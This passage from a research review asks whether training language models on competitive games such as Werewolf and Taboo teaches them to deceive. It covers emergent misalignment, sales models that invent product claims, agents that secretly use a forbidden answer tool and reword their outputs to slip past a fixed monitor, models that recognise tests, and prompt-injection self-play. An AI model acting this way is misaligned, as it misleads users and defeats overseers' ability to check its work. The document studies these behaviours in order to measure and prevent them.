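In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models to write sales pitches, campaign statements and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, the model wrote competing messages, and 20 simulated people chose between them. Training then raised the probability of the message that the majority chose. The figures below are from a version in which the model also learned to predict the audience's comments. They show the percentage of messages that GPT-4o flagged for each problem.

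| Problem | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Misrepresented product | 0.91 to 1.27 | 2.28 to 2.60 |
| Disinformation in campaigns | 5.70 to 7.23 | 5.08 to 6.41 |
| Populist rhetoric in campaigns | 26.69 to 29.87 | 23.02 to 24.97 |
| Disinformation on social media | 1.66 to 4.79 | 7.78 to 5.53 |
| Encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media | 1.60 to 1.86 | 0.98 to 1.37 |

El and Zou emphasise relative increases, such as 188.6% more disinformation in Qwen's posts, which in absolute terms is about three more posts with disinformation in every hundred. Most of the other increases were smaller, but nine of the ten figures rose even though the researchers had told the models to stay truthful. The exception was Llama's social media disinformation, which fell.

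Everyone in the audience read the same messages, so the model could not target gullible people as Williams and colleagues' model did. One pitch said that a watch case was made of silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. The bargaining games did not show whether training for profit teaches a model to lie about its goods in this way. El and Zou's results suggest that it can, though the effect was small in this case.

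The gain in persuasion carried over to people, who preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 56.2% of 925 comparisons. False claims probably explain little of this. GPT-4o flagged false claims in only 2.6% of the trained model's pitches, and even if all of those pitches won because of the false claims, that would raise the win rate only 1.3 points above 50%. With a simpler training method, the share of products Qwen misrepresented rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, while its win rate in sales barely changed. As in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, training seems to have increased dishonesty, but the dishonesty seems to have added little to the models' persuasiveness.

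### Narrow training, broad effects

The experiments so far rewarded influence, so it isn't very surprising that the models later tried to influence people by bad means. In emergent misalignment, by contrast, training on one narrow task makes a model behave badly on unrelated tasks. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained an undisclosed security flaw. The model then gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on a set of unrelated questions, for instance proposing that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers. With GPT-4.1 the figure was about 50%.

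*LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the effect extends to lying. It used MASK, a test that first establishes what a model believes and then checks whether the model contradicts that belief under pressure. When bad medical advice made up 1% of an otherwise ordinary training set, the honesty scores of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B fell by 25% and 8% of their original values, respectively.

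A second test checked whether the models' answers contradicted their own reasoning. Llama's deception rate on it did not rise steadily with the share of bad advice in the training data. The rate was 25.7% after training on ordinary data alone, 21.1% with 5% bad advice, 30.6% with 30% and 26.7% with 50%. Judging by the published percentages, this test had only about 180 questions, so differences of a few points could easily be chance. The difference found in a further experiment, in which Llama trained on conversations that simulated users had rated highly, could also easily be chance. Its deception rate was 30.5% when 10% of the users were biased and 27.9% when none were.

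The finding on MASK has some independent support. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), training Llama-3.3-70B on risky financial advice lowered its honesty score from 56.3% to 46.2%. All of that training data was bad, so the result supports the claim that the effects of bad data can spread to dishonesty, but not the claim that 1% bad data is enough.

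Attempts in 2026 to reproduce emergent misalignment had mixed results. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) confirmed it in GPT-4o, where deception rose most, by 23.1 percentage points. But when they trained 12 open models on insecure code, only two became misaligned in both runs, and each had more than 200 billion parameters. The effect also appeared in all four large models in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026).

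Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect in a smaller, 14-billion-parameter model by training it on risky financial advice. They found that the effect depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Training on a little good advice seemed to realign the model and protect it from further bad advice. But once the researchers shortened the good answers to match the length of the bad ones, they could misalign the model again.

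Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, add that the usual misalignment rate depends on the choice of questions and judge, and can rise because a model has lost ability rather than because its character has worsened. Across eight models and 13 training sets, models with similar rates could behave very differently. The rate alone therefore can't establish whether a model has become deceptive.

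Most of the training experiments on word games and hidden-role games used models with 4 to 14 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein's results suggest that broad changes in character are more common in larger models. If so, the game experiments might not show changes that the same training would cause in the larger models that companies sell.

### Do the rules contain the lesson?

The main reason to doubt that game training would have the same effect is that a werewolf's lie is part of the game, whereas insecure code and dangerous medical advice are plainly harmful. An experiment by Betley and colleagues supports this doubt. They trained another model on the same insecure code, but with prompts in which the user asked for it, for example to teach a class about security. That model did not become broadly misaligned. They suggest that models generalise from the intent the answers seem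 to show. Inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the bad behaviour to the training prompts, relies on the same idea.

Lies in a clearly labelled game of Werewolf may stay contained in the same way, but the label would need to strongly affect when models lie. In *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (2026), untrained models announced their next move in a strategy game and then chose it. Their announcements were false 65% of the time when they had permission to lie, and 44% of the time even without permission.

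Bargaining prompts, unlike the werewolf role, usually don't permit deception. Wei and colleagues' prosecutor model was supposed to keep to the evidence, and El and Zou told their models to be truthful, but training that rewarded winning taught both to break these instructions. A bargaining model that makes up market prices is much closer to these cases than to a model playing a werewolf.

There is also a hint that honesty inside and outside games has a common basis. Casey and colleagues found that two methods other researchers had developed to make models more honest in other settings also reduced deception in the Four Bridges game. One of them adjusts a model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty, and stronger adjustments produced less deception. Dishonesty learned in a game might therefore spread to other settings, but it doesn't have to. The adjustment acts on everything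 the model writes, whereas training on a game could teach a habit that only the game triggers.

The analogy with insecure code suggests an experiment that could settle much of the question. A developer would train two copies of a large model on the same winning Werewolf speeches. The first copy's prompts would explain the game and say that players may lie, while the second's would present the speeches as coming from a real village deciding whom to banish. If only the second copy became less honest with customers, explaining the game would have kept the dishonesty from spreading beyond it. If both copies became less honest, and lied even when they gained nothing by it, the explanation would have failed to prevent the spread, and the change would look like one of character. If both lied more only when they had something to sell or hide, the lying would have spread beyond the game but would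 still depend on an incentive, as it seems to in Wei and colleagues' models.

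## How transfer could be measured

If a model becomes more persuasive after thousands of rounds of Adversarial Taboo, the contest may have taught it to steer people. The improvement could also come from general conversation practice, or just from extra training. A researcher could tell these explanations apart by training several copies of the same model differently.

### Four copies of one model

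One copy of the model plays Adversarial Taboo. A second plays a cooperative version with the same words and turn limit, in which both players win if the partner says the secret word. The speaker still has to work out what her partner is thinking and lead him to the word without saying it, but she has no reason to hide her purpose and he has no reason to resist. A third copy solves logic puzzles without a partner, using the same amount of computation. A fourth gets no further training.

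Suppose each copy then tries to persuade people in a new setting, with these hypothetical results:

| Copy | Persuasion success | Gain over the row above | Likely source of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30% | | |
| Logic puzzles | 34% | 4 points | Training with rewards of any kind |
| Cooperative game | 38% | 4 points | Practice at conversation |
| Adversarial game | 41% | 3 points | The contest |

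The effect of the contest is the adversarial copy's change minus the cooperative copy's:

(A₁ − A₀) − (C₁ − C₀),

where A and C are the two copies' success rates, before training (0) and after it (1). Here the effect is (41 − 30) − (38 − 30) = 3 points. A researcher who compared the adversarial copy only with the untrained one would have credited the contest with 11.

A company deciding whether to release the adversarial copy should consider all 11 points, because the copy is just as persuasive to customers even if the gain came from ordinary practice. The 3 points are relevant to the narrower question of whether competition teaches something that cooperation doesn't.

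The comparison includes the puzzle copy because training with rewards can improve a model for reasons that have little to do with the rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes a model that gained 29.1 points on a mathematics test after training with correct rewards and 21.4 points after training with random ones. Similarly, in the SPIRAL experiments, practice at noughts and crosses alone produced most of the gain in a game about deception.

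*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) compared models trained on harmful medical advice mainly with matched copies trained on correct answers to the same questions. Training on correct answers alone lowered an 8-billion-parameter Llama model's refusal rate on harmful requests by 19 points. If Kaplan had used the untrained model for comparison, he would have attributed that drop to the harmful advice too.

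The cooperative game could be an unfair comparison if it is too easy. Under GRPO, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all earn the same reward. If partners guess almost every word, the model trained on the cooperative game will learn less than the one trained on the adversarial game, for reasons unrelated to competition. The researcher could forbid more of the obvious clues, as ordinary Taboo does, until the partners succeed about half the time.

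The researcher should also choose the length of training in advance. He et al. would have reached different conclusions about new games if they had looked only at step 180 or only at step 240.

### Skill or willingness

The adversarial copy might score 3 points higher because it persuades better, or because it tries more often. Smith, Guo and colleagues (2026) provide a way to separate the two in *Inter-Agent Influence*. They trained no models, but had six existing ones try to get approval for things that deserved rejection, such as computer code with a security flaw. Three models acted as reviewers, and one of them, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was also one of the six influencers. The prompt told the influencer to use persuasion, deception or coercion, or to use none of them in the baseline conversations.

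Their simplest estimate is that instructing the influencer to deceive raised the approval rate by an average of 31.4 percentage points across three kinds of review. This average includes conversations in which the influencer told no lies, so it depends on willingness to deceive as well as skill.

The other estimate is the effect among those who attempt it. One way to get this is to keep only the conversations in which the influencer made a false claim and later admitted it, which gives 34.3 points. But this over-represents models that readily admit their false claims. Claude Sonnet 4.6 acknowledged its false claims 18% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so 100% of the time.

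Smith and colleagues therefore also used a method that keeps every conversation. The instruction to deceive raised the share of conversations with a false claim by 75.3 points. If it affected approval only by producing those claims, its whole effect must come from these extra attempts, and the effect of an attempt is

0.314 / 0.753 = 0.417,

or about 42 points.

That assumption was partly wrong. Even when the influencer made no false claim, conversations under the deception prompt ended in approval 18 points more often than comparable baseline ones. One likely reason is that the baseline conversations stopped at the reviewer's first decision, while the others continued after a rejection, so the reviewer had more chances to approve. Influencers also made claims that nobody could check, such as which traffic a server would admit, and the scoring didn't count these as false. Allowing for such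 effects lowers the estimate to about 36 points. A new experiment could avoid part of the problem by making every conversation the same length.

The measured effect of coercion depends partly on whether models are willing to try it. Instructing models to coerce raised approval by only 5.9 points, partly because Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused in about 95% of its conversations. Training that only removed those refusals could make the increase in approval larger without making any model better at coercion.

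The same could happen with game training. Suppose that, when told to deceive, the cooperative copy lies in 40% of conversations and the adversarial copy in 80%, and that each copy's lies raise its chance of success by 30 percentage points. The instruction would then raise the cooperative copy's overall success rate by 12 points and the adversarial copy's by 24, even though both lie equally well. If both copies lied in 40% of conversations, but the adversarial copy's lies raised its chance of success by 60 points instead of 30, the overall increases would again be 12 and 24 points, this time because the adversarial copy was better at lying.

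Comparing the effect per attempt can mislead when training changes how often a model lies. A copy that lies in only 40% of conversations may pick the ones in which a lie is likely to work. If training makes it lie in harder cases too, its average success per lie can fall even though its skill hasn't declined.

Neither estimate shows what a model does when nobody asks it to deceive. The persuasion prompt is more revealing because it included an instruction not to make anything up. The influencer still made a false claim in 57% of those conversations, compared with 3.5% at baseline. A model would be in much the same position if a company instructed it to sell honestly.

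### Games, models and people

The researcher should test the four copies on tasks that range from near transfer to far. New hidden-role and word games are the nearest. The researcher should score what each copy says separately from whether it wins, and include unfamiliar opponents, because the hidden players in He and colleagues' study improved only against the opponent they had trained with.

The next way to measure transfer is through conversations with other models. It is practical to run thousands of these, but the results can depend heavily on the target. In one of Smith and colleagues' tests, two models had to agree on a time for a meeting. With the persuasion prompt, the influencer got its preferred time in 36.3% of conversations, up from 2.7%, but another 34.9% ended with no meeting. This happened most often when Claude Sonnet 4.6 offered a compromise and the influencer turned it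 down. A copy that had learned to hold out for a win could look very persuasive or useless, depending on the target.

To test the copies on people, the researcher could adapt the experiments by Akbulut and colleagues. Participants rated a belief from 0 to 100, then either talked with a model for at least five turns or read a set of information cards. They then rated the belief again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus. In the new experiment, each participant would talk with one of the four copies, chosen at random. The topics should vary, because the model in the original experiments influenced financial choices the most and health choices the least.

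The last kind of test measures honesty in ordinary use, when the model has not been told to influence anyone. For example, a customer asks whether she can get a refund, or a user asks whether the model has finished a task. Some questions should give the model a reason to mislead and others should not, to show whether any new dishonesty depends on an incentive. MASK would suit this test. Comparing matched copies is far more informative than correlating the scores of 12 unrelated models.

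The researcher should run the honesty tests twice, once with the model's written reasoning on and once with it off. Kaplan trained a copy of Qwen3.5-9B on medical advice, three-quarters of it harmful. He asked questions that tested whether the model would seek more resources or influence than it needed. With reasoning on, its answers were about as good as those of a copy trained on correct advice. With reasoning off, it gave the acceptable answer 30 percentage points less often. If the harmful effects of game training are similar, a test with reasoning on could miss almost all of them.

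### Counting lies or false beliefs

Measuring deception by counting false statements would miss a shift from outright lies to partial ones, like the one in He and colleagues' model.

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-Turn RL*, proposed measuring what the listener comes to believe. In one of their tasks, a seller tries to get a buyer to visit a house with known features. Their measure, belief misalignment, is

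M = (1/n) · (Σ |φᵢ − bᵢ| after − Σ |φᵢ − bᵢ| before),

where φᵢ is 1 if the house has feature i and 0 if it doesn't, bᵢ is the buyer's belief that it does, and n is the number of messages from the seller.

Suppose the house has no garage, and the buyer at first thinks there is a 50% chance of one. The seller truthfully says that the last owners never had trouble parking their two cars. The buyer now thinks a garage is 90% likely. A count of false statements would be zero, but the buyer's error about the garage has grown from 0.5 to 0.9.

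The researchers compared five measures with human judgement. Twenty people rated how deceptive the speaker was in 60 conversations from four tasks, including Deal or No Deal.

| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Size of the change in belief, in either direction | 0.738 |
| Share of messages judged deceptive | 0.672 |
| Share of messages judged false | 0.609 |
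| Average rating of deceptiveness by a model | 0.584 |

With only 60 conversations, the gap between the top two measures could easily be due to chance. But the second measure also has a conceptual flaw: a seller who corrects a buyer's mistake changes a belief, and so would score as deceptive. Belief misalignment has a larger advantage over counting falsehoods, and that advantage is easier to explain because much deception works through hints and omissions.

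In these experiments, a language model estimated the listener's beliefs. A researcher working with people can ask them what they believe before and after the conversation. But a false belief may also come from the speaker's honest mistake, so the researcher still needs to check what the speaker believed.

Belief misalignment also doesn't capture manipulation that creates no false belief, such as making someone feel guilty. In conversations about public policy, Akbulut and colleagues found at least one tactic of this kind in 30.3% of the model's replies when they prompted it to use such tactics, and in 8.8% when they gave it only a goal and an instruction not to deceive. The second condition is closer to how a company would use a model, so it is better for detecting a change in propensity.

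Abdulhai and colleagues also used their measure as a training reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the house seller and rewarded it for keeping belief misalignment low. Its misalignment score fell to 0.11, 77.6% below the ordinary instruction-trained version's 0.49. The base version, a closer comparison, scored 0.42, so the improvement is large compared with either version.

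The trained seller scored 0.40 on the task itself, compared with 0.53 for the instruction-trained model. Greater honesty may not explain the lower score, since a copy trained with another method, and only to do well at the task, also scored 0.40. A copy trained to imitate a filtered set of conversations scored 0.52 on the task and still reduced belief misalignment to 0.25.

These results come from new conversations about houses, so they don't show whether the honesty carries over to other tasks. The researchers also used the same measure for the reward and the final test, so the seller may have learned partly to satisfy the model that estimated the buyer's beliefs. A researcher who trains a model against one measure of deception should test it with another.

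### Enough trials, and enough training runs

Telling a success rate of 50% from one of 55% takes about 1,560 trials per arm, meaning per group in the comparison. This assumes the usual 5% significance level and 80% power, so that the experiment would detect a real difference of this size four times out of five. The standard approximation is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² · [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

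where p₁ and p₂ are the two success rates. Halving the difference roughly quadruples the number of trials. To tell 38% from 41%, as in the hypothetical results above, a researcher needs about 4,160 per arm. If each person has one conversation, the cooperative and adversarial copies alone require more than 8,300 people. That is a large study, but Akbulut and colleagues recruited more.

The formula treats every trial as independent, but ten replies to one question are not ten independent trials. *evalci* (2026), a paper on software for comparing models, explains that treating them that way makes the result look more precise than it is. Kaplan avoided this by treating each question as one unit, however many paraphrases of it he used.

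The training run raises the same problem on a larger scale. All 4,160 conversations with the adversarial copy come from a single trained model, which may have turned out unusually persuasive by luck. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) uses the term pseudoreplication for counting related observations as if they were independent. With more conversations, researchers could measure that copy better, but they still wouldn't know what another run of the same training would produce.

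Differences between runs can change a study's conclusion, as they could have in Zhang and colleagues' vote-steering experiment. In *Phantom Gains* (2026), one self-training method raised a model's accuracy in one run and lowered it in two others, although the runs differed only in their random starting point. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025), repeating the same training gave a small Llama model harmfulness scores from 0.73 to 0.82.

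With k training runs per arm and m trials per run, the standard error of the difference between two arms is roughly

√(2 · [s²/k + p(1 − p)/(km)]),

where s is the standard deviation between runs and p is the typical success rate. Suppose s is 4 points and p is 40%. With one run per arm and 4,160 trials, the standard error is 5.8 points, far too large to detect a 3-point effect. Ten runs with 416 trials each use the same number of conversations, and the standard error falls to 2.1 points.

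To detect 3 points with 80% power in this case, the researcher would need nearly 40 runs per arm. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) gives a similar estimate for a reasoning test, about 40 runs per arm to detect 3.2 points with 90% power. Results from other kinds of training vary less between runs. In *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026), three nearly identical runs of reinforcement learning differed by only about 2 points. If s were 1 point, about 12 runs per arm would be enough.

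The researcher should therefore train one arm several times before deciding how large the experiment needs to be. This is affordable with small models like those in most of the game studies, and the same number of participants can be spread over more runs.

If the experiment finds no difference, the researcher should report how large a difference it could have missed, as Kaplan does. With a standard error of 2.1 points, an observed difference of zero has a 90% interval of about 3.4 points either way, so the 3-point effect could still exist.

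### When the model recognises a test

Models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 12 models could distinguish transcripts of the two. Scores ran from 0.76 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, or worse because it treats the test as having no real consequences.

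Comparing the copies with one another would remove this problem if they all recognised tests equally often, but training can change how often a model does so. In Kaplan's experiments, the untrained model and the copies trained on medical advice mentioned being tested in their reasoning for 11% to 15% of questions. After training on risky financial advice, the figure was 34%. A copy trained for thousands of rounds in a contest might likewise mistake a sales conversation for another game.

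Asking a model afterwards whether it recognised a test is not a good check. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) points out that the model's answer doesn't reveal whether it had recognised the test while it was replying. An alternative is to tell the model that it is being tested and see what changes. In *Value Leakage* (2026), the researchers added a note to each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation, and the measured bias fell sharply. If the models had already assumed they were being tested, the note should have made little difference.

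The researcher could add such a note to half the conversations in every arm. If the note made all the copies more honest by the same amount, the difference between them would probably not be due to some copies recognizing the test. If the note changed the cooperative copy's behavior but not the adversarial copy's, the adversarial copy might already have been treating the conversation as a test.

### Deceiving people who agreed to take part

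Unlike a Werewolf player, a person who joins a study has not agreed to be deceived. But if the researcher warns participants that the model may lie, they will be more suspicious than ordinary customers, and the experiment may underestimate the effect. One compromise is to tell them in advance that some information in the study may be false, without saying which, and to explain everything afterwards.

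Akbulut and colleagues limited the possible harm by inventing the charities, investment funds and food supplements in their experiments, so that nobody could, for example, go on to buy the supplements. An ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised the work, and participants had to pass a quiz on the explanation they received at the end.

This protection was weaker for public policy, because the policies were real. A participant may understand that the model was trying to sway her and still keep the opinion it gave her. A survey some weeks later could check for this. The researcher could also test the copies on other models first and drop the conditions that produce the most harmful lies, so that fewer people hear them.

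## Safeguards that have been tried or proposed

A developer can try to keep deception out of a model during training, correct it afterwards, or limit what reaches the public. Several methods have done well in tests, but very few of those tests used a model trained on a competitive language game. The main exceptions involved attack-and-defence games that researchers designed to make models safer.

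### Changing what the game rewards

Zhang and colleagues rewarded models only for naming the hidden roles in Avalon and Werewolf, so lying could not increase their reward. A company that wants better reasoning from such games could train on that task alone. It should reward the model's guesses, not its effect on other players, because in Sarkar and colleagues' study, models playing crewmates made up evidence when their reward depended on convincing others. Zhang and colleagues didn't measure honesty outside the games, so it is unclear whether a model trained this way would mislead customers less than one trained to win.

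Developers can limit overfitting by stopping training when results on held-out games start to fall, but partial lies were already common by that point in He and colleagues' training. Developers could instead penalise deception directly. Abdulhai and colleagues did this with an AI house seller, though it was not trained on competitive games.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tried a more elaborate penalty in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. Their "game" is a contest between an agent that carries out tasks and a monitor that tries to catch it cheating, not a language game. Evaluators usually see only an agent's final result, so an agent that secretly looks up the answers can outscore one that does the work.

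The monitor reads the full record of what the agent did. It either reports no problem or makes an accusation, quoting the suspicious behaviour and the evidence for it. A program checks that the quotations are real, and a third model, the verifier, judges whether they support the accusation. In a simple version, the monitor scores 1 for a correct accusation, 0 for correctly reporting no problem and −1 for any mistake. The agent's payoff is

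R − λV,

where R is the reward for the visible result, V is the verifier's score for a supported accusation (from 0 to 1), and λ sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose cheating earns 1, honest work earns 0.4 on average, and the penalty λ for being caught is 1.2. If the monitor always catches the agent, cheating earns −0.2. If it catches the agent with probability q, cheating earns 1 − 1.2q on average, which is more than honest work earns when q is below one half. The penalty therefore works only if the monitor keeps up with the agent, so the researchers trained the two together.

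With a perfect verifier and a large enough penalty, both players are provably honest in every equilibrium. This still holds when the verifier makes errors, if its average error is always below 0.5 and the penalty is large enough to account for that error. A correct report of no problem scores 1 more than a false accusation, so average errors smaller than half that gap can't make the false accusation the better choice.

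The researchers started from models that had already learned to cheat and tested them on several tasks. In a role-play, the agent had a hidden motive or had made a mistake, and a user asked about it. In a question-answering task, the agent could use a forbidden tool that gave the answers. The table shows the results for Qwen3-8B.

| Training | Deception in role-play | Use of the forbidden tool | Correct answers without the tool |
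|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.0% | 0.1% | 33.2% |
| Reward for results only | 30.9% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| With general helpfulness and safety data mixed in | 18.1% | 99.8% | 0.0% |
| With a simple fixed monitor | 80.1% | 37.0% | 35.1% |
| With the new monitor, kept fixed | 96.6% | 24.8% | 37.6% |
| With the new monitor, trained alongside | 7.2% | 0.0% | 47.4% |

The role-play figures are imprecise, with a margin of about 18 points on the 7.2%, but the advantage over a fixed monitor is much larger than that margin. With a simple fixed monitor, deception fell at first and then rose sharply as agents found wordings that got past it. One agent secretly earned commissions on expensive brands but claimed to recommend them for their quality.

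The method did not reduce honest performance on the question task. In the role-play, the agent scored 2.41, compared with 3.16 for an agent trained only for results. Deception could raise that score, so the drop may not reflect a loss of ability. A 3-billion-parameter monitor worked about as well as a larger monitor on the 8-billion-parameter agent.

Li, Liu and colleagues did not test the method on a game-trained model. A penalty on every lie would make a werewolf's role unplayable, but penalising lies is better suited to bargaining. The game program stores what the goods are and what each side will accept, so a verifier could penalise invented market prices and false claims about the goods while still letting a buyer keep her limit private.

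### Practice at resisting

Competition can also make a model harder to manipulate. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, trained one model to play both sides of a safety game. As the attacker, the model rewrites a harmful or harmless request to mislead the defender. It then replies as the defender, and a separate judge model scores the exchange. The attacker does well if a disguised harmful request gets a harmful answer or a suspicious-looking harmless request is refused, so the defender can't win by refusing everything.

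For a simplified version of the game, the researchers proved that a defender in equilibrium answers every request safely. The defender can always refuse and score zero, so its average score in equilibrium can't be below zero. If some request produced a harmful reply, which scores below zero, the attacker would send that request every time and bring the average below zero. The proof assumes the judge's scores are correct, and real training may never reach equilibrium.

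Another test added ordinary conversations to the training, pairing harmless requests with replies that the model had written before the safety training. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-14B. The last column is the win rate of its ordinary answers against GPT-4o's.

| Training | Harmful replies to disguised requests | Harmless requests answered | Win rate on ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|---|
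| None | 74.2% | 99.2% | 36.9% |
| Defence against fixed attacks | 51.4% | 98.3% | 22.5% |
| Self-play | 27.2% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Defence against fixed attacks, with ordinary data | 50.5% | 98.8% | 35.5% |
| Self-play, with ordinary data | 37.2% | 96.9% | 38.1% |

Self-play made the model much safer than practice against fixed attacks, but its ordinary answers got worse. Adding ordinary data to the training restored their quality but reduced the safety gain. The loss of quality also varied between models. With the same mixture, Llama-3.1-8B's win rate fell from 24.7% to 21.4%.

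The SPAG researchers took the same precaution in their Taboo training, but neither team tested whether ordinary data keeps deception from spreading. Results from Li, Liu and colleagues are not encouraging, because general helpfulness and safety data did almost nothing to stop their agents from using the forbidden tool when doing so was advantageous.

The safety gains were smaller against multi-turn attacks. For Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of one multi-turn attack fell from 76% to 66%, while the success rate of a single-message attack fell from 21.8% to 10.8%. Sales conversations and word games also take several turns, so this kind of practice may protect less well against manipulation in them.

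The model that learned to resist attacks also practised writing them. Liu, Jiang and colleagues tested its safety and general ability, but not whether writing attacks had made it more manipulative towards ordinary users.

### Releasing only the defender

OpenAI trained a separate model to write prompt injections and does not release it. Prompt injections are instructions planted in a web page, email or file to make another model act against its user's wishes. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes how this attacker learned by self-play against a varied group of defenders. In early experiments with only one defender, attackers often settled on a narrow set of tricks.

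The researchers mixed in tasks from OpenAI's standard training to keep the attacker honest and good at following instructions. A developer would want something close to this from a game-trained model, which should deceive only while playing. But the researchers mainly report how well the attacker attacks, so it is hard to judge whether it stayed honest.

In smaller experiments, defenders that faced a learning attacker became more robust than those that faced a fixed one. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. According to OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed against 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections, with no loss of normal capabilities. On deliberately difficult attacks and tasks that the researchers had kept out of training, it resisted at rates ranging from just over 50% to 89%.

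A developer could train a separate attacker and defender for Adversarial Taboo and release only the defender. That would keep the model with the most practice at manipulation away from the public, although the defender would also learn something about how people steer a conversation. This wouldn't help a company that wants to sell a bargaining model, because the company would have to release the model trained to persuade.

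### Asking for the bad behaviour

Inoculation prompting changes the training prompts instead of the reward. Suppose a developer wants a model to learn negotiation from transcripts in which good negotiators sometimes lie. She adds an instruction such as "invent a rival offer" to the training prompts and removes it when she deploys the model. She hopes the model will learn to lie only when asked.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this in four settings. In the one closest to persuasion, they trained models on 24,000 Reddit replies that were both persuasive and toxic. A model whose training prompts asked for "a very mean and disrespectful response" later gave less toxic replies to ordinary prompts than a model trained without that request and given a safety instruction only after training. Its replies were also slightly more persuasive, according to a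 model acting as judge. The judge may have preferred politer replies, but the model became less abusive without losing persuasiveness.

The wording of the request can matter a great deal. In a test of whether a model flatters users who make arithmetic mistakes, "Behave as if the above solution is correct" worked well in training, while "Respond as if the above solution is correct" worked much worse. Requests that produced more of the bad behaviour before training generally gave better protection, with correlations from 0.57 to 0.90 in the four cases where this could be measured. The protection may weaken with longer training, and two of the six models became more willing to misbehave when asked.

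A separate paper by Tan and colleagues, also called *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), found that the method reduced emergent misalignment. Later results suggest that models can often still produce the behaviour. In one test by Dubiński and colleagues, inoculated models gave misaligned answers 6% of the time, compared with 11% without inoculation. The rate rose under some harmless-looking instructions, including one to adopt an "HHH" (helpful, honest and harmless) character. In another test, the training data led models to identify as Hitler. One inoculation prompt stopped this completely in ordinary use, but when the researchers gave the models that prompt again, they identified as Hitler in 90% of answers.

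*Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) tested a version of inoculation that uses an invented word to mark bad behaviour at an earlier stage of training. The misalignment score was 0.21 under the ordinary prompt, but rose to 0.38 when the prompt mentioned a sandbox, 0.43 for a simulation and 0.51 for quarantine. A game-trained model might react similarly to a prompt that mentions points or opponents.

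Other researchers have tried to make the method more precise by including the request only in examples that show the bad behaviour (*Don't Inoculate Everything*, 2026). The clean examples have neutral prompts, unrelated statements or negated versions of the request. The paper reports that fewer prompts then bring the bad behaviour back. In Werewolf, a developer could similarly give permission to lie only in the werewolves' prompts.

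Inoculation may work better for games than for harmful advice. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), which proposes small add-on modules in place of prompts, found that models often did not give bad medical advice or behave in similar ways when prompted to, perhaps because they refused. Models readily lie in games, so prompts that ask for lies should be easier to use.

However, Wichers and colleagues tested only training by imitation. In self-play, a request to lie would make the model lie more during the games, so training would have more lies to reinforce. To avoid this, they suggest letting the model reply to the ordinary prompt and adding the request only when updating the weights. Other researchers have tried a related method in reinforcement learning, but apparently not on a model trained on competitive language games.

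### Steering a trained model

A developer can adjust a trained model's internal activity as it writes. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* describes how to find a direction in that activity associated with honesty. The researchers gave a model 50 scenarios in which it had made a mistake and a user asked about the mistake. They told the model to answer truthfully in one version of each scenario and to deflect the question in the other, then fitted a simple classifier to distinguish its internal states in the two versions.

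The model's state at each fragment of text is a long list of numbers, h. If v is the honesty direction, with length 1, and ρ measures how far h lies along it, one method replaces h with

h + (s − ρ)v

whenever ρ is below a boundary m. This moves the state to a target s on the honest side and leaves it alone if it is already past the boundary. Suppose m is 0 and s is 2. States at −3 and −0.5 both move to 2, while a state at 1 doesn't change. A gentler method reflects the state across the boundary, so −3 becomes 3 and −0.5 becomes only 0.5.

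The researchers tried both methods on the impostors in Among Us, with Llama-3.3-70B playing every role. The impostors' win rate fell from 51% to 5% with the first method and to 20% with reflection. Honest impostors reveal their role, so greater honesty would explain the drop, but a model that had only become worse at the game would also lose more often.

The first method had the stronger effect, but it lowered Llama's scores on general tests. Much ordinary text fell near the boundary or on the wrong side of it, and the method altered that text too. Reflection preserved Llama's abilities better. On Qwen3.6-27B, the first method also preserved the model's abilities. Both methods require access to a model's internal workings, so a company can't use them on a model it reaches only through another company's service.

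Nobody appears to have steered a model that had trained on competitive language games. The nearest test used the Llama model whose honesty score on MASK had fallen to 46.2% after training on risky financial advice. Steering raised the score to 79.4% with the first method and to 74.6% with reflection. The researchers had found the steering direction before the harmful training, so a developer might be able to find the direction before game training and still use it afterwards.

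The method might also help with partial lies, because the researchers counted omissions as dishonest. It is less likely to fix false claims that the model has come to accept, like some of the prosecutor's claims in Wei and colleagues' study.

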